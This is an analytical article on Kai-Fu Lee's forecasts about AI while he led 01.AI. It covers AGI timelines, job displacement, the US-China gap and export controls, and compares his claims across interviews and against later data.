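# Kai-Fu Lee's public views on the future of AI while leading 01.AI

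## Who is Kai-Fu Lee, and what had he predicted before founding 01.AI?

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist, investor and author from Taiwan who has spent most of his career in the American and Chinese technology industries. He founded and runs 01.AI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Beijing, and chairs Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests mainly in Chinese start-ups. A prolific forecaster, he wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018), about the contest between China and the United States, and co-wrote *AI 2041* (2021), about life twenty years later, before founding 01.AI. Both books take a position on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and on what happens to work as machines improve. Lee has kept forecasting on these subjects since 2023, now as the head of a company with a financial stake in the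 outcome.

Lee built his technical reputation in speech recognition. A 2023 TIME profile reports his claim that he created the world's first large-vocabulary speech-recognition model for his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. The system used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In a 2018 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee recalled that some ideas similar to deep learning, the method behind most current AI, already existed when he was a student. He said there was not enough data to make them work.

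After jobs at Apple and Silicon Graphics, Lee moved to Beijing in 1998 as the first director of Microsoft's research lab there. The lab became China's most prestigious training ground for ambitious software engineers, according to Brent Crane's January 2025 profile of Lee in The Wire China. Google hired him in 2005 to run its Chinese business, and Microsoft sued over his employment contract before the companies settled. Lee says that Google's share in China rose from 9 to 24 percent while he was there. He resigned in September 2009, four months before Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Within days of resigning, he had raised $115 million for the fund that became Sinovation Ventures. By early 2025 the firm managed about $3 billion, some of it from Chinese government bodies. Lee therefore wrote both books as an investor with a stake in Chinese AI. The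 Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020) mentions this as context for *AI Superpowers*, which it says "can come across as very pro China", but does not question his integrity.

Lee started 01.AI in March 2023, according to The Wire China, though TIME dates the launch to July. The company set out to build foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and usable in many applications, and it named its family of language models Yi. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was worth more than $1 billion within eight months. The early Yi models were open, meaning that anyone could download and run their trained weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a paid or hosted service. Lee usually calls open models "open source", although their developers often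 withhold the training data and code.

### AI Superpowers (2018)

The argument of *AI Superpowers* begins with deep learning. *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book (Lee, 2018), describes networks of many layers that train on huge amounts of labelled data and find correlations too subtle for people to notice. One of its examples is a lending app in which the charge left in an applicant's phone battery correlated slightly with repayment. The method needed a great deal of data and a measurable goal, such as a low default rate. Each system also worked in only one domain, so a program that beat the world's best Go players could not play chess.

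Lee also argued that AI research had produced one true breakthrough in about sixty years, deep learning, and that by 2018 it was roughly a decade old and widely understood. He thought the field had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which people would apply known algorithms to one industry after another, much as earlier generations had applied electricity. Brilliant researchers mattered less in such an age, in his view, because deep learning improves with data. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the best way to improve a system was to get more data and "not to go hire three brilliant scientists".

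Finally, Lee asked which country had what implementation requires. SuperSummary's study guide quotes the four ingredients his book names: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment.

Lee estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and three to four times as much data on each, because people in China paid, travelled, shopped and ordered food through their phones. He rounded this to a tenfold advantage in data. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, the interviewer asked whether Tencent, which owns WeChat, really had more data than Google. Lee granted that Google probably had more users worldwide, but said that data from people who share a language and habits could be worth more than a larger but scattered collection. He added that WeChat alone covered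 what Americans spread over sixteen services, from Facebook to eBay.

Lee argued that competing in a brutal home market had trained Chinese entrepreneurs. Many had begun by copying American products, and the survivors had learned to iterate quickly and do the "hard, dirty, ugly work" of making an application profitable. He acknowledged that the United States had more of the top scientists, by his count ten to one among the thousand or so leading experts. But he said China had more of the next hundred thousand and far more of the next million, which gave it the engineers "to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI".

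Lee said the Chinese government supported AI mainly by signalling that it was a priority. In an excerpt that the Asia Society published, he calls the victories of Google's AlphaGo program over the best human Go players China's "Sputnik moment". Less than two months after the 2017 match against Ke Jie, the central government issued a plan to make China the centre of global AI innovation by 2030. Lee knew of no central funding attached to the plan, but he said that banks that had read it became more willing to buy AI software and that companies in his own portfolio sold more.

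*How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) summed up the book as a prediction that China would overtake the United States within a decade. In the excerpt, Lee made the milder claim that skilful use of AI would be China's best chance to "catch up with — and possibly surpass" the United States. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that his whole case assumed no second breakthrough like deep learning was on its way, and that this assumption "may very well be wrong". If another breakthrough did come, the United States would probably lead it.

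The same reading of history shaped his view of AGI. In the 2018 essay, Lee wrote that reaching it would take "dozens of big breakthroughs" and that nobody knew enough to estimate a date. TIME later summarised his 2018 position as "decades away", which fits his telling the Council that he was "pretty confident" human-level intelligence would not arrive within twenty years. As the 2020s began, he still put AGI "many decades away" in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*. His standard for AGI was high then. The 2018 essay lists self-awareness and emotions among the requirements, along with reasoning, planning and common sense, so a system could do most cognitive work as well as people and still not meet it.

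Lee worried about the effect of even narrow AI on jobs, because he thought most jobs consisted of repeated tasks that a narrow system could learn. He devoted the later part of *AI Superpowers* to a society with less routine work. Many technologists favoured a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional state payment to every citizen. Lee objected that people get meaning as well as money from their jobs, and he expected depression, addiction and suicide among those who lost their work and received only the payment. His own illness partly shaped these views. After a lifetime of hundred-hour weeks, he was diagnosed with advanced lymphoma in 2013, which convinced him that he had put work too far ahead of his family.

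In the book, as quoted by SF Magazine, he proposed a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who spend their time on care work, community service or education. Lee (2017) had outlined an earlier version in a New York Times essay, with a conditional basic income and higher taxes on the companies that AI would enrich. His favourite example was medicine, where AI would make the diagnosis and a larger number of less expensively trained carers would explain it, listen to patients and reassure them.

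The plan depends on there being enough jobs that people will not hand over to machines. A questioner at the Council challenged Lee on this, pointing to apps that already offered counselling. Lee answered that emotional skill has no clear right or wrong answers to train a system on, and that many patients would refuse a machine even if it did an acceptable job. He expected these jobs to serve as a stopgap for "a couple of decades". *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*, an Asia Society report on another of his talks, judged that either a basic income or Lee's subsidies would take more political cooperation than seemed feasible.

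### AI 2041 (2021)

Lee wrote his next book, *AI 2041*, with Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science-fiction writer who had once worked for him at Google. It consists of ten short stories set twenty years ahead, with commentary from Lee on the technology in each. He wanted the stories to include only technology that engineers could plausibly build by then, and called the result "scientific fiction". In *Twenty Years From Now*, Parsons (2021) connects the format with Lee's belief that too much gloom about AI could become self-fulfilling.

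The third story, "Twin Sparrows", takes place in South Korea, where orphaned twins grow up with AI companions that teach them. Lee used the story to explain language models a year before ChatGPT was released. These models learn without human labels. A developer splits a vast amount of text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, then has the model repeatedly guess the next token and adjusts its weights after each error. This first and most expensive stage is called pre-training. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, which providers usually price by the token.

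In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, an interview with Gardels about the book, Lee said that the kind of training used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, removed the old bottleneck of needing experts to label everything. He thought that such models had mastered some notion of context, though they sometimes produced nonsense, and that they got "better and better" with more data and computing power. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, meaning that performance improves predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. But Lee said that unless someone found a way to make AI smarter without simply adding data and computing power, "we may never reach a true artificial general intelligence".

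The book ruled out AGI by 2041. In a passage that readers have posted to Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, Lee lists creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, emotions and consciousness among the problems on which the field had made little progress. Solving them would probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning", and because the field had produced only one in sixty years, he doubted it would produce a dozen in twenty. He also advised people to stop treating AGI as the ultimate test, because he thought it was narcissistic to use humans as the gold standard.

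*AI 2041* took a similar view of work to its predecessor, but was somewhat more optimistic. It predicted that AI would eliminate routine jobs in offices and factories while creating new ones in areas such as robot repair and data labelling. In his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Lee calls for retraining people for creative work and for jobs that depend on human contact, and for raising the pay and status of those jobs.

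Lee has since claimed some credit for the book. He told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that the power of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was what "Chapter 3 was about", and that he had only failed to see it coming so fast. The 2021 interview supports his claim about the method. But he partly admitted in the 2024 conversation that more than the timing had surprised him, since it had seemed "inconceivable" to him that training a model to predict the next word would lead to AGI. *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from the book by Lee (2021), still locates the power of AI in "single-domain tasks", a limit that ChatGPT made look obsolete. He also recalled thinking that "five or six more huge breakthroughs" were necessary, but the forecast had been a dozen in the book and dozens in the 2018 essay.

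### The objection from ChatGPT

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, which was awkward for readers who had taken *AI Superpowers* as a promise of Chinese leadership. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China a story, which he called apocryphal, about a senior Chinese official who phoned Lee to ask how the Americans had come up with ChatGPT if China was going to be the AI superpower. The story is evidence only of how critics saw Lee. In the same article, Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, said the prediction of Chinese leadership "seems to have been premature". Lee declined to be interviewed for the article, which appeared in January 2025, the month the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its cheap and capable open models.

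The criticism is fair to the book's main claim but less so to its reasoning. Lee had said in 2018 that a new breakthrough would probably favour the United States, and ChatGPT came from such a breakthrough. He was wrong to treat the age of discovery as over for practical purposes. His argument about data held up less well. At the Economic Club, he maintained that his comparison of data to oil still held, because generative models also improve with more data. That is true, but by his own description these models learn from "all the text in the whole world", while the advantage he had claimed for China was in records of what its consumers did on their phones.

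## How soon does Lee expect AI to match people, and what does he expect it to do to jobs?

ChatGPT led Lee to expect AGI decades sooner. In 2021 he had ruled it out before 2041, but in 2023 he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it" and that by other measures it was "within grasp". TIME's definition of AGI, however, did not include the self-awareness and emotions that Lee had required in 2018.

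### When Lee expects AGI

By early 2024 Lee was describing AI as already superhuman. That February he told The Economic Club of New York that the best system had an IQ of roughly 300, though he added that this was "not IQ exactly". He based the figure on a test where, he said, a person would be lucky to score 55 and the best AI scored 90. The test was probably MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, which he had cited with the same score a month earlier on a World Economic Forum panel in Davos. Lee thought that only a few hundred PhDs, each answering questions in their own field, could match the machine. Such a test mostly measures breadth, so a system can beat every individual on it and still do worse than a lawyer at law. Lee himself named hallucination, the tendency of models to produce false statements, as the biggest near-term problem.

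In the same talk he conceded that OpenAI "was proven right" without the five or six further breakthroughs he had thought necessary, and he credited its engineers with surprising 99 percent of the AI community. At Davos, however, he had not challenged Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, when LeCun argued nearly the opposite. LeCun said that language models were reaching their limit because developers had already used almost all public text, and that machines would need a new design to learn from video how the physical world works. When the moderator asked whether LeCun was correct, Lee joked that "Yann is always right!" and turned to the money that companies could make from text models in the meantime. The two positions are compatible only if AGI does not require an understanding of the physical world. Lee seems to think it does, since he later called AI that acts in the world through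 robots a "milestone for AGI".

He made that remark in a December 2024 conference interview, the transcript of which appears in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024). When the interviewer mentioned that some people thought o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, was already AGI, Lee cited an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. By his account, Epoch looked at how much OpenAI's models had improved between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), assumed that a second improvement of the same size would produce AGI, and concluded that this would come with GPT-6 or GPT-7, around 2030. Lee called the prediction "quite reliable". Sun's headline and summary instead give seven years, which would mean late 2031. That number does not appear in the transcript, which the site translated and shortened, so 2030 is the safer date to attribute to Lee.

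Extrapolating from GPT-2 and GPT-4 can suggest when the next jump of a given size will come, but their history does not show that one more such jump is enough for AI to match people. That crucial step in the argument is a judgement. The date also depends on the pace holding up, and Lee said in the same interview that each increase in computing power was producing less improvement than before. He expected reasoning models to make up some of the difference, because they use more computing time to work through a question before they answer. He also qualified his prediction for 2030, saying that AI would be able to do more things than people can, but perhaps never everything that people can do.

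Lee made a more specific forecast in an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. He expected AI to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize within three to four years, according to the published summary of *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (Mitchell, 2026). The recording appeared in May 2026, but Mitchell refers in it to 2025 as the current year, so Lee probably meant 2028 or 2029.

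AI has already helped produce work of at least Nobel rank in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). A month earlier, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics for under $3 each on average. Lee's 2030 date therefore looks much less bold than when he endorsed it. Still, these were problems with checkable answers, which much cognitive work lacks.

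Forecasters remain more than twenty years apart. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. His date is close to Kai-Fu Lee's, but he predicts a higher level of ability. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Jason Lee's article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), on the Korean site Prism Agenda, compares two forecasts that are even further apart. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The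 panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. But part of the gap comes from the definition, and Kai-Fu Lee did not define his 2030 forecast as exactly as LEAP did.

### Why he does not want to build it

Lee believes that AGI might be close, but he has not wanted to pursue it. At Davos he said that at 18 he had dreamed of finding out how human cognition works, but that he was now more interested in creating value. He compared the language model to an engine. When people invented the automobile, he said, "no one ever wanted to teach it to walk". They put engines into cars, then trucks and aeroplanes, and he thought AI companies should likewise build many products around the models they already had. He was less interested in whether a model resembled a human brain. He said engineers could patch a model's failures by attaching a search engine to correct its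 facts or a mathematics program to do its sums, though he conceded that this was inelegant.

By December 2024 this had become a rule at 01.AI. In the interview that Sun published, Lee said that the company's researchers were not to run "overly ambitious AGI experiments". His reasoning makes sense for a small company, which can let universities and large laboratories make the discoveries and then follow them, as he proposed at Davos. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because a system that does most cognitive work as well as people could also build the applications, while an engine cannot design a car. If Lee is right about 2030, a start-up that makes those applications has only a few years before the system's owner can produce them too.

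### Danger and regulation

Lee acknowledges the fear that AI could threaten human existence, but the dangers he describes in any detail involve people misusing it. He told TIME that someone might use a powerful model to create weapons or to manipulate others with misinformation, and that "a lot more needs to be done". He told the Economic Club that people could also use AI to design a biological weapon, get around airport security or manipulate elections.

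The moderator in New York, Caroline Hyde, asked Lee about a six-month pause in AI development, which many people had called for in 2023. He said he would favour one if somebody could enforce it and reliably detect violations, but he thought that impossible because AI has no equivalent of the special materials that inspectors can look for in a nuclear programme. He dismissed building a shut-off code into AI chips as science fiction, and expected curious researchers to find the hardware they needed regardless of the rules. His argument is more convincing for small projects than for large ones. In December 2024 he himself talked about training runs on 100,000 chips or more, which would require a facility that is hard to hide.

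When Hyde asked whether he was optimistic about self-regulation, Lee said no, because greed would lead companies to rationalise their actions, as it had in social media. He wanted governments to start by applying existing laws, such as those against fraud and false advertising, to what AI produces. Companies that promised to regulate themselves should then have to state how, be measured on it and face consequences if they fell short. He advised governments against inventing a new way to regulate generative AI, since they probably could not understand the technology well enough. Fraud law suits deepfakes and deceptive products, but it offers little protection against the biological weapon that Lee also mentioned, because prosecution comes after the harm.

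A month earlier, at Davos, he had said "I'm absolutely against regulation", which, taken literally, contradicts both the Economic Club talk and his comments to TIME. The panel was discussing open models, and several speakers had just warned that new rules might make it impossible to publish them, so Lee was most likely objecting to limits on who may develop and release a model. He has consistently been more willing to accept rules about what companies do with their models. He also had a stake in the matter, because 01.AI was then releasing its models openly.

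### What he has predicted about jobs

Lee has forecast job losses since 2017, when he told CNBC that AI would probably replace half of human jobs. He later said this would take ten years, according to *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* (Ma, 2024). By January 2019 his forecast was smaller and further off. *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019) reported a television interview in which he also expected the worst disruption for drivers to take 15 to 25 years. Lee returned to the 2017 number in March 2024, when an interviewer asked whether it still held with three years to go. His latest estimate, from December 2026, appears in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026).

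| Date | Share of jobs | Deadline | Wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 2027 (ten years, added later) | "will probably replace 50% of human jobs" | Ma |
| January 2019 | 40% | 2034 (15 years) | robots will replace the jobs (paraphrase) | Reisinger |
| March 2024 | 50% | 2027 | "uncannily accurate" | Ma |
| December 2026 | more than 40% | none given | 40% is "a very conservative estimate" | Ganglani |

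Lee explained the December 2026 estimate by saying that language models and agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had advanced faster than he predicted. He was correcting the 2019 forecast with a weaker claim, although it sounds like an escalation. The new estimate was "more than 40 percent" with no new deadline, while less than three years earlier he had stood by 50 percent by 2027.

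AI can replace a worker once it is able to do the tasks in that person's job, but it displaces the worker only when an employer hands those tasks over to it. Total employment falls only if the economy does not create enough other jobs, so AI can displace millions of people while the number of people in work rises. Ganglani cites a McKinsey projection that the United States will lose about 36 million jobs and gain about 41 million by 2035. Even so, some 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven displaced workers has a smooth path to a new job.

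Lee switches between these claims without saying so. In 2024 he defended the 50 percent forecast by saying that generative AI had put everybody "on the bandwagon". That is evidence about what people think AI can do, and he gave no count of jobs lost. In *靠什么赢在AI时代* (2026) ("How to win in the AI era"), an August essay for the state newspaper People's Daily, he wrote that human jobs and income could multiply even if AI took on 80 percent of the work. People carry out fewer than 1 percent of their ideas, he argued, and AI would free them to try the rest. He had said much the same about software in July. IT之家's *李开复：当 AI 编程超过人类，最不需要担心的是程序员被替代* (2026) reports him saying that AI now wrote over 90 percent of the code at many companies, but that programmers being replaced was the last thing to worry about.

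Yet in February 2024 he had ridiculed a version of this argument, telling the Economic Club that chief executives who promised to move their staff on to more complex work were making excuses. "How many more complex things are there?" he asked. The two positions are hard to reconcile. The difference may partly reflect his audiences, since he gave the hopeful account to Chinese readers and at a 01.AI product launch, and the bleaker ones to business audiences in New York and Macau.

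### Whose jobs go first

Lee has changed his view of which workers are most at risk more than he has changed his percentages. In 2019 he talked about drivers, chefs and waiters as well as office staff. By 2024 he expected white-collar jobs to disappear faster, beginning with routine work in departments such as finance and legal, along with customer service and the early stages of a sale. In the December 2026 video interview that Ganglani reported, he said the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things", including analysis, brainstorming and strategy. Five years earlier, *AI 2041* had listed strategic thinking as an ability on which AI had made little progress.

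Lee has also moved manual work up his list of safe jobs. At a book event in August 2026, according to 东方财富网's *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026), he said that people could not beat AI anywhere there was data. He thought open-ended manual jobs such as plumbing would be harder to replace than standardised assembly-line work for five to ten years, because every home's plumbing goes wrong differently. He expected jobs that depend on trust, such as nursing and teaching, to last longest. In a 2024 interview he had told Fortune that people would refuse to accept faked empathy from machines for at least 50 years, up from "a couple of decades" in 2018. But a month before that interview he had told the Economic Club that AI characters "make wonderful friends" and that many children would have them.

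Lee's most concrete example is a Chinese company that made what he called very ordinary games. He told the Economic Club that it went from 1,300 employees to 800 in one month, a 38 percent cut, by using AI instead of graphic artists to generate all its images. But Lee did not name the company, and he told the story to encourage executives to adopt AI, adding that "that kind of speed should appeal to you".

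In *对话李开复* (2026), an interview with Song Sihang of the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Lee said that companies no longer needed middle managers who only pass information up and down, and that those who only manage people were in growing danger. He said one person with full responsibility for a result, directing a few AI workers, could already outperform a traditional team. He was more cautious in People's Daily, where he advised large established firms to retrain their best middle managers for this role and avoid sudden change. In the December 2026 interview, he said a human has to stay in charge because AI "can't take accountability". Lee sells management software of this kind to chief executives, so he has a commercial interest in promoting this prediction.

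Lee told the Economic Club he was open to the idea that people would adapt over 30 to 50 years, as they had before, but said that this time the old jobs would vanish quickly and the new ones would arrive late. He thought companies could realistically offer six months of retraining, at about the cost of a severance package. As a stopgap, he suggested that educated workers in outsourcing centres compare language models' answers and explain which was better.

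Lee worries most about poorer countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, which have many routine workers and no large AI companies to tax. This is one of his most consistent views. In December 2026 he again proposed taxing the wealth AI creates to support displaced workers, and repeated that poor countries would lack "the AI tycoons to tax".

### What has happened so far

Lee also told the Economic Club that 2024 would bring the first measurable job losses from AI, and that the change in the figures would be "very pronounced". Two years later, economists still disagreed about whether the data showed such losses. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes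 in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that young people were also losing ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

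The American and French results support one of Lee's predictions, that the damage would appear first in office work that language models do well, but they show nothing close to the loss of half of all jobs. With a year left, the 2017 forecast is wrong if "replace" means that people lose their work. It could be right only as a claim about what AI is able to do. The 2019 forecast runs until 2034 and could still come true.

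Some researchers doubt that even much better AI would quickly put most people out of work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly eliminate everyone's job, although he expects jobs to change radically. In an essay published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to be able to take over completely less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. Part of his evidence comes from speech recognition, Lee's own field, where a commercial dictation program reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but gave consumers almost no benefit for the next two decades. Lee, who had reached 96 percent on a narrower task as a student, recalled to Mitchell that he had repeatedly told Bill Gates that full speech recognition was five years away.

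## Who does Lee think is ahead in AI, the United States or China?

Lee thinks the United States leads in inventing AI, while China follows closely and is better at turning inventions into products. In February 2024 he told The Economic Club of New York that he stood by the view in *AI Superpowers* that the "U.S. is better at innovation, China is better at execution". He said China would "surely catch up" if the field had entered a phase of execution, but the United States would hold its lead if breakthroughs kept coming, and hold it longer if its companies kept their discoveries secret.

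This claim is more cautious than the book. In 2018 Lee expected execution to matter more than breakthroughs, whereas in 2024 he described both outcomes without choosing between them, which makes the claim hard to refute. His later remarks imply that breakthroughs did continue. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier*, an interview from November 2024, he credited OpenAI with revealing a second scaling law, which is behind its reasoning models. By his own rule, continued breakthroughs should have kept the United States ahead, and it has kept its lead.

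By December 2025, Lee had changed his mind about secrecy. In a talk for Stanford University that month, transcribed as *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), he said that once an American company releases a new technology, its competitors soon work out roughly how the company did it, even if it publishes nothing. They can also distil the model, which means training their own models on its answers. This version of the theory is easier to test, because it predicts that China will stay a short distance behind even while breakthroughs continue.

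In the same talk, he blamed China's late start on the pragmatism that he thinks makes its largest technology companies good at execution. Before ChatGPT, he had been "on a crusade" to persuade these companies to buy the chips that language models require, but they saw no clear way to profit.

In May 2024, while launching a free assistant of his own, Lee thought that Chinese consumers still had nothing comparable to ChatGPT to get excited about. He said that "none of the Chinese chatbots or tools have been good enough" (Rai, 2024, *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*). But in another interview, he said that some Chinese assistants did match the original ChatGPT and that the public still needed educating (Geopolitechs, *Kai-Fu Lee's latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*). By March 2025, he believed that DeepSeek had given China its "ChatGPT moment" (Liang and Li, *China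 hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*).

### How far behind is China?

Lee has often measured China's lag behind the United States in months. NBC New York reported an estimate he gave at a private equity conference in September 2024. He gave a smaller one a month later while launching 01.AI's Yi-Lightning model, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). In March 2025, he told the Reuters reporters Mo and Wu that the gap had narrowed further. He gave later estimates in a Bloomberg interview transcribed by the blogger mvark (*Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*), an interview with the consultancy Capgemini (*Open vs. closed AI models*), and a Fortune interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (*'Chinese companies are born to make money'*, 2026).

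| Date | China's lag | What Lee was comparing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 6 to 9 months (about 15 for weaker models) | language models | NBC New York |
| October 2024 | 5 months | top models, citing a blind-test ranking | TMTPost |
| March 2025 | 3 months in some core technologies, ahead in some areas | individual technologies | Mo and Wu |
| November 2025 | 3 to 6 months | foundation models | mvark |
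| 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Chinese and American models in general | Capgemini |
| November 2026 | 6 to 12 months | Chinese open models against those of the biggest US companies | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. For the October 2024 estimate, Lee cited a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Yi-Lightning had overtaken a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released five months earlier, so the estimate probably reflects when one Chinese model passed one American model in that ranking. The March 2025 estimate covers only the areas where China was doing best. In the longer version of the interview that The News reprinted, Lee named infrastructure software engineering as a field where China was ahead.

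The gap in Lee's estimates shrinks until March 2025 and then widens again, so they do not show China steadily catching up. The ranges are broad enough that the gap may have stayed near six months throughout. Lee has described it as stable. In November 2025 he said he had been giving the figure of three to six months "for a year and a half", but 14 months earlier he had said six to nine. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, because models gain more in half a year when they improve faster.

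Outside estimates of China's lag are in the same range. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, put it at three to six months in May 2025, based on public Elo ratings, which rank models by their results in head-to-head comparisons. In June 2026, Shen reported an estimate of "100 days" in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*. Ahmed (2026) warned in November that the lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Lee's latest upper limit of twelve months is longer than any of these. However, public rankings include only released models, so they may understate the lead of a company with a stronger unreleased model.

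### Have export controls failed?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Lee told the Economic Club in 2024 that these export controls were a "short-term inconvenience". He said a persistent team could overcome them by paying more, taking longer and hiring more people. It might not produce the best model, but it could build "a pretty good one as we've demonstrated".

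01.AI's example showed little about how a small Chinese company would manage without the chips that the rules were meant to keep out, because 01.AI had those chips. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips when it saw the ban coming, according to Rai, and Alibaba, one of its investors, supplied more of the powerful H100s. Lee said that 01.AI had trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China".

In March 2025 Lee called the controls a "double edged sword" because they had created short-term difficulties but also forced Chinese companies to innovate. That December he told the Stanford audience that they were a "nuisance". He argued that they mostly prevented enormous training runs, which Chinese companies did not want and probably could not afford. He said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could train models in other countries. He also said Chinese chips could handle inference, which he expected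 to be a much larger workload than training, though he admitted that the chips were not yet very cost-effective.

Lee's statements from 2026 are less consistent. He told Capgemini that "the jury is still out" on the controls, but at a Shanghai conference that July he said they had "failed" to contain China, according to a profile published with the transcript of *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*. He attributed any chip shortage to frugality or insufficient supply. In an undated quotation on the CEOInterviews.AI page *Kai-Fu Lee*, he says he had once thought the controls might work, because training requires so many chips, and that people had underestimated how clever Chinese engineers are.

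Lee is right that the controls failed if they were meant to stop China from making competitive models, but they seem to have had more success if the aim was to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. In the Stanford talk, Lee conceded that most Chinese chips were of little use for training models, and that even Huawei's were "well behind Nvidia". The "100 days" estimate that Shen reported also came with the qualification that China still lagged in computing power. This makes it difficult to blame frugality alone, and "insufficient supply" is hardly an alternative to export controls, since the controls are meant to cut supply.

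Lee was more careful in the Fortune interview, where he said the controls had shaped the Chinese strategy of building good models with fewer resources but denied they were the main reason for it. Both can be true if Chinese companies would have been short of money anyway. In another quotation on the CEOInterviews.AI page, he says Chinese models are cheaper because the companies are "poor" and have raised less than 10 percent of what the American giants have. This is plausible for a start-up but less so for ByteDance, which he told the Stanford audience was China's most profitable technology company. Lee would answer that such companies choose to spend prudently, but whether he is right is hard to tell while they cannot freely buy the best chips.

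The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were cracking down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Ahmed names distillation as one target. The crackdown may be a harder test of Lee's theory, because he had counted distillation among the ways that followers keep up. However, Graylin and Triolo's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on the Shanghai conference, found that the shortage of computing power was real but that the Chinese industry was adapting to it.

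### What do Chinese companies want?

"Chinese companies are born to make money," Lee told Fortune, and he said that winning a race to AGI mattered less to them. In the earlier Stanford talk, he had compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each hoping to reach AGI first, to four geniuses competing for a Nobel Prize, and Chinese companies to a study group whose members compete but also learn from one another's open models. He expected the leading companies of both countries to reach AGI within 6 to 12 months of each other, so he saw little sense in spending a trillion dollars on experiments when a company could spend a billion, learn from those who had spent the trillion, and then compete on its business model.

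The argument depends on whether reaching AGI first brings a lasting advantage. Lee told Capgemini that it was unlikely, "though not impossible", that the first company to do so would crush its rivals. He based this largely on how closely Chinese models had followed American ones in the past. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI, as central to the policy debate. If the leading company's models speed up its research, a six-month lead could grow, and its rivals might be unable to catch up by copying.

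Lee also rejects the idea that China's open models are part of a government plan to compete with the United States. He told Fortune that Chinese companies are "venture funded just like the American companies" and want to serve their investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and that President Xi Jinping called that year for an "independent, controllable" system of AI software and hardware.

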